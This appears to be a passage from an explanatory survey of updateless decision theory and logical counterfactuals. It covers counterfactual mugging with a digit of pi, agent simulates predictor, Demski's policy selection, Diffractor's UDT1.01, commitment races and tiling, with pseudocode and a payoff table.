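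This approach also weakens the spurious counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem. A claim that the $10 is worthless can't prevent the agent from testing a hypothesis that promises $10 for taking it. In Troll Bridge, crossing would yield the promised reward if the troll blew up the bridge only in response to inconsistency. If the troll also blew it up in response to tests, the agent would learn from actual explosions not to cross. Demski similarly says that agents that learn by trial and error, without reasoning about logic, do nothing wrong by avoiding a fire that has burned them every time.

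Tests have the same limits as exploration, and the requirement to test infinitely often is of little use to an agent with one important decision to make. For several interacting agents, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies the agents can converge to. Folk theorems allow a wide range of stable outcomes, so the theory probably won't single out one correct way to play each game, which fits Slepnev's doubt that any algorithm could.

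The method also needs a reward that the agent can observe. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that scores each round by its own balance would find that paying Omega after heads always loses $100. To learn to pay, it would have to include the other branch in its reward, but it never sees that branch. A utility such as the probability of a string under the universal prior raises the same problem, because no experiment will reveal its value. Conditional expectations can still rank actions by their effect on such a utility, but the agent cannot directly check the ranking.

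## Choosing which mathematical facts to ignore

More time to reason usually gives an agent a better idea of how its utility depends on its action, but in some problems it leaves the agent worse off. Under UDT, an agent chooses its policy without first discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out, but it can still discard every possibility that a proof rules out. Under Dai's rule, for example, a new theorem changes the distribution that the agent's mathematical intuition supplies, and the agent uses the new distribution to compare policies.

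### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of one half. A policy of paying then has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

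The digit is 8. An agent that works this out knows that paying will cost it $100 and bring it nothing. Written as a fixed definition of utility, the problem looks like this:

```
def world():
    policy = agent()
    pays   = policy("even") == "give $100"
    if digit_of_pi(10000) is even:
        return -100 if pays else 0
    return 10000 if pays else 0
```

The program for the ordinary mugging averaged two branches, so learning how the coin fell didn't change what any policy was worth. Here only one branch runs, and PA can prove which one. An agent that searches for long enough proves that paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0, so it refuses, even if it compares whole policies.

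*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about a similar problem of Dai's, argues for paying anyway. Imagine an AI that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a program that will face Omega. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive the program's winnings. Only whether the program pays matters, so the AI is in effect choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers the two equally likely takes the bet. If the AI later faces Omega itself and wants to act as it would have programmed a successor to act, it has to pay too, even if it has a proof that the digit is 8. It seems to need a "logical prior", a permanent set of probabilities for mathematical sentences, and it seems to have to keep caring about worlds it knows are impossible.

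The post's author found this conclusion startling, because by then the digit may be as obvious to the AI as 2 + 2 = 4. But the argument requires paying only when Omega cites a fact the agent was uncertain about when it would have accepted the bet, and no sensible agent would have bet on 2 + 2 being 5.

The even odds also depend on how Omega picked the digit. A commenter noted that Omega's motives don't affect a physical coin toss, but an Omega that knows π could pick even digits on purpose and collect $100 every time. If the agent gives probability r to Omega doing this and otherwise thinks the parities equally likely, paying has an expected value of 4,950 − 5,050r dollars. It should therefore pay unless it is more than 98% sure that Omega is cheating.

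A more basic difficulty is that Omega also needs a logical counterfactual. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done if it had checked the digit and found it even, but an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. Omega could tell the agent that the digit is even and give it no chance to check, which makes the question clear but changes the problem. Omega could instead edit the agent's code so that the calculation returns "even", if it can find every place where the code relies on the digit. One commenter on the post proposed that Omega compare the length of the proof that an even digit leads the agent to pay with the length of the proof that it leads the agent to refuse. Another commenter objected that the digit's parity might itself have a very short proof, in which case the agent could lose the prize whatever it was disposed to do.

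*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to assign a "quality" to theories that may be inconsistent. A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, and a statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory that includes it. This attempt also had trouble with Omega's claim about what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

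### Agent simulates predictor

Someone who refuses to pay in the mugging can point out that refusing leaves the agent richer in the only world that exists. This defence isn't available in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010, distilling earlier examples by Dai and others. In *Example decision theory problem* the following year, Slepnev described it as showing that an agent with lots of computing power can do worse than one with little.

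The predictor in this problem can't run the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA and prove that PA is sound, but it checks proofs only up to length N. The agent uses PA with no limit on proof length. As before, action 1 takes the opaque box alone and action 2 takes both.

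```
def predictor():
    for each ZFC proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "agent() == 1": fill the box and stop
        if it proves "agent() == 2": leave it empty and stop
    leave it empty

def agent():
    for u in 1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0:
        if PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
           for some action a:
            return a
    return 2
```

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

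1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that action 2 yields 1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes on its first pass. It can't find a proof that action 1 yields 1,001,000, because it would take action 1, get 1,000,000, and so show that PA had proved something false.
3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that action 2 yields 1,000. For the same reason as in step 2, PA can't promise more than this for either action or 1,000 for action 1, so the agent takes both boxes on its third pass.
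4. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This argument assumes that PA is sound, which ZFC proves, and it is short enough for the predictor to find if N is large.
5. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty.

A program that returned 1 without reasoning would get $1,000,000. The same kind of agent also gets $1,000,000 if it and the predictor exchange theories, so that the agent reads ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches PA without a limit. The agent can no longer follow the predictor's search to the end, but it can quickly prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes action 1. It then proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and takes that action. In the first version, the agent's computing power lets it learn the prediction as a settled fact before it sees that the prediction depends on its action.

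One reader suggested that taking both boxes could be right in the first version, because the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. But the same reader was troubled that PA proves "action 1 yields 0" without also proving "action 1 yields 1,000,000". A commenter on Slepnev's post called the predictor's stronger axioms an unfair advantage, and noted that if each theory had the other's consistency as an axiom, both would be inconsistent.

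*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* argues that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, as Agent Simulates Predictor does about bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* takes an example from Soares and Fallenstein in which a human plays Slepnev's number game against a UDT agent that can simulate the human. Both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10, so a human who understands the agent writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1. If the agent couldn't foresee the human's number, the human would have much less reason to ask for so much.

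### Choosing early and thinking later

An agent could avoid these losses by thinking less, but it would lose the benefits of thinking on every other problem. A logically updateless agent instead chooses its policy based on its early mathematical beliefs, and the policy determines how the agent uses anything it proves later.

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds such an agent from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences. Suppose that by the time it must act on problem n, the agent can run the market to stage n. It also picks a much earlier stage f(n), such as log n, and does the following:

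1. It runs the market to stage f(n).
2. For each policy p in a pool, it uses these early prices to estimate E(U | the agent selects p).
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except in rare rounds when it explores by selecting one at random.
4. It runs the market to stage n and gives the later prices to the selected policy, which returns an action.

A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as input. One policy in the pool is "take whichever action has the highest expected utility at stage n", which leaves the decision to the later stage. Another is "take one box, whatever the later prices are".

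At stage f(n), the number n may be too large for the market to have prices for any sentence that mentions it, so the agent estimates the utility of an unspecified problem x for which it would choose its policy at the same stage. The pool of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most estimates would be inaccurate, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be an overestimated one. With slow growth, traders can spot a consistent overestimate and bet against the top policies until it disappears.

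In the mugging, the early price of "the digit is even" is about one half, so the agent selects a policy of paying and follows it even after learning that the digit is 8. This works as long as the digit is too hard for the market to calculate by stage f(n). In agent simulates predictor, the predictor also runs a market, up to a stage between f(n) and n. If f(n) is early enough, the predictor can work out which policy the agent selects, so the agent gains by selecting one that takes only the opaque box. The best policy depends on how the predictor fills that box. If it puts in $1,000,000 whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will leave the other box, the best policy takes both boxes almost 5% of the time and averages nearly $1,000,050. If it puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its probability that the agent will leave the other box, the best policy always takes only the opaque box.

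In another of Demski's cases, a creator runs an agent only if it can predict from the agent's code that the agent will plant flowers. Planting them is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. An agent that selects its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant them. However, if it knows from the start, through its axioms or its senses, that it exists, it has no reason to plant them, even when making its earliest choice.

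For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski's guess is a policy of cooperating with a probability slightly above the estimated probability that the other player will. Two players with this policy would push each other towards certain cooperation. But each could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other, so this cooperation isn't stable.

Demski argued, without having checked in detail, that Troll Bridge defeats policy selection whichever f the agent uses. With a slower f, the early market takes longer to find the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, but it eventually finds it as long as f keeps growing. Christiano doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's wealth favoured crossing. Demski replied that the proof would wipe out that trader in the version where proved sentences are immediately priced at $1.

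Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", but it suggests an answer to the puzzle about logical counterfactuals. An agent inside a decision problem has no function from actions to results. It can recover something like one by going back to an earlier state, when its decision was still open, and calculating ordinary conditional expectations there. Each early state gives a different function, and Demski doesn't think any of them is the correct one. On this view, the question of what would have followed from another action has no answer until we specify how much the agent has worked out.

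### Observations that nobody planned for

A policy can respond sensibly to mathematical facts the agent learns later only if the agent allowed for the possibilities when it selected the policy. This is easy for the parity of one digit, which needs a table with two entries, but a table of responses to every possible 100-digit message would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, Diffractor (2024) tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computation. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent could have written its response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it couldn't or didn't. When an unplanned observation arrives, the agent has no prepared response to follow, so it has to estimate what its earlier self would have wanted.

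*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides this estimate into four groups of terms. Causal terms cover the action's effects on the future, such as losing $100 to Omega. Retrocausal terms cover its effects on the past, such as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. Acausal terms cover its effects on other branches, such as the $10,000 that Omega pays on odd. The fourth group, which Diffractor hadn't expected, corrects for the earlier self's belief that the later self will make predictable mistakes because the later self will overlook the special power of early commitments. The last three groups depend on measures of influence, so they should matter little to an agent that thinks such cases are rare.

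This approach is closer than policy selection to how a limited agent would have to work, because the agent needn't choose a complete program at the start. But the agent has to reconstruct the views of an earlier self that never considered the question. The series also looks unfinished, since its index lists only five of the ten planned posts and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

### Too early or too late

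Choosing its policy from an earlier state lets the agent pay Omega even when the digit is easier to calculate, but Demski points out that the agent must then take crazier possibilities seriously. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that can run its market for a million stages selects its policy after about 20. To select its policy at stage 100, it would need to run the market for about 10³⁰ stages.

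In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs agent2(), an agent that has never considered a connection between its own program and agent2() may prefer to take both boxes, even though the two programs have the same output. If it selects "take both boxes, whatever I learn", it gets only $1,000.

A slightly better informed agent assigns probability one half to the two outputs always matching and one half to their being unrelated. If they are unrelated, it considers both predictions equally likely. It also expects to learn whether the outputs always match or are unrelated before it acts.

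| Policy | If the outputs match | If they are unrelated | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 501,000 | 251,000 |
| Take one box if they match, otherwise both | 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 750,500 |

This agent selects the third policy and does well. It knew no more than the first agent about which outputs match, but it knew what a match would mean for its utility. An early state is good enough if the agent understands how each later discovery would bear on its choice but doesn't yet know the facts that would take away its influence. Such a state may not exist. If Omega used the first digit of π instead of the 10,000th, the agent would probably know the digit before it understood the problem.

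The trade-off also depends on how the agent represents utility. With utility over histories, a logically updateless agent can keep U unchanged and freeze its distribution over histories at an early stage. But U then has to score histories that can't occur. A correct step-by-step record of a program that calculates the 10,000th digit of π ends in 8, so a record that ends in 7 contains a false step, and it is unclear how much the agent should care about what happens after that step. The programmer can avoid this problem by listing two programs, one with the parity fixed as even and the other as odd, each with a weight of one half. The agent then pays Omega regardless of what it proves about π. However, the programmer must decide in advance which mathematical facts to treat this way.

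If utility is a fixed definition, the agent learns something about U itself when it learns the digit. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a commenter compared resolving logical uncertainty to resolving uncertainty about the agent's utility definition, and tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay. After the proof, the agent knows that paying makes U equal −100 and refusing makes it 0, so if it wants U to be high, it should no longer rely on its earlier estimate of 4,950. Agent simulates predictor is different, because ignoring the calculation there raises the actual value of U from 1,000 to 1,000,000. An agent whose utility is a fixed definition therefore has a much stronger reason to be logically updateless in that problem than in the mugging, but from an early state, it can't always tell which kind of problem it will face.

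If utility is defined over sentences, the agent has to keep its early values as well as its early probabilities. Once it proves that the digit is even, "the agent pays and the digit is odd" has probability zero, and the averaging rule no longer determines that sentence's value. The early values of two equivalent sentences may also differ, so a policy the agent selects before recognizing the equivalence may depend on which wording it considered. The agent can correct this mistake later only if the policy allows it to.

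### Where to start

Richard Ngo suggested letting a still earlier state decide how to use the state at f(n). If f is the logarithm and there are a million stages, the agent would make this first choice after about four stages. Demski thought it better to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An agent may hand control to entities that we don't believe exist if it updates too little, and may miss chances to cooperate with agents like itself elsewhere if it updates too much.

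Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, doubts that there is a general solution. In a comment on Demski's post, he argued that adding levels protects better against harmful knowledge, but also gives power to a very early selector that makes silly decisions. To choose the right starting point, the agent has to know which information it wants to use. It can know this only if it happened to start with the right prior, or if it has already thought for a long time and so has learned the facts it wanted to ignore. Soto allows that some choices of f may work better than others in the actual world.

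Choosing a starting point is harder when there are other agents. In the number game, an agent that selects the policy "write 9, whatever I learn about the other player" gets $9 if the other player foresees this and writes 1. If both players select this policy, both get nothing. This creates a commitment race, in which each player wants to commit before it learns that the other has. Each therefore has a reason to choose its policy earlier, when it understands the game less well.

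An agent can discourage such demands by giving in only sometimes. If it answers a 9 with a 1 half the time, and otherwise writes a higher number, a player who demands 9 receives $4.50 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. But this deters only players who look at the agent's policy before they commit. The players also need similar ideas of what is fair, or each may see the other's offer as greedy.

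*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent can resist this kind of influence by committing before it simulates the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Does updatelessness solve most problems?

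Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) responds to people who expect sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such conflicts by being updateless. Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs to maximise expected value by its prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because of failures to coordinate and "trapped priors", early beliefs that later evidence can't dislodge. For example, if an agent starts out 99% sure that other players will give in, it may commit to always writing 9. It then ignores any evidence that most players also write 9, and keeps losing.

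One reader objected that updatelessness should prevent failures like trapped priors and commitment races, since it seems odd for an agent to choose a policy with predictably bad results. Soto answered that the results aren't predictable from the agent's prior, which is the only standard an updateless agent uses. This seems right, because an updateless agent avoids a commitment race if its early beliefs already include a good estimate of the danger, and whether they do is in doubt.

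Soto also reports Yudkowsky's view that superintelligences would be clever enough to find an outcome where no side could do better without another doing worse. Soto replies that they would first need compatible beliefs or notions of fairness, and he knows of no convincing argument that most of them would have these.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes following the theory's recommendations as cooperating with one's past self. On this account, an agent that pays Omega after calculating the digit is cooperating with the earlier self who would have taken the bet, and paying needn't look best by its present beliefs. This makes the payment easier to understand, but it leaves open which past self the agent should cooperate with. The agent would have accepted the bet when it had just heard of Omega but refused it when it had just finished the calculation.

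Dai himself writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that UDT raised more problems than it solved. The open problems he lists include how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions. He also asks how humans, who don't have their own source code, should reason about correlations between their decisions and those of others. As far as he knew, nobody had definitive solutions, and most of the problems were "wide open".

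Later work has made more progress on whether an agent will keep to its policy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent preserves them in its later versions. Earlier research on tiling required an agent to prove that its later actions would meet some standard. To trust a successor that used the same theory, the agent needed that theory to establish that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, but he didn't show that their properties tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

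A logically updateless agent needs a result like this, because its early choice is useless if its later self abandons the policy when it learns the digit. In 2017 Demski expected that a policy selected early would rarely have reason to replace itself with another of similar speed, since it could use the later prices to work out what the other policy would do and do the same. He wasn't satisfied with this kind of stability, because the agent would be locked in. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wishing it had chosen differently, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.
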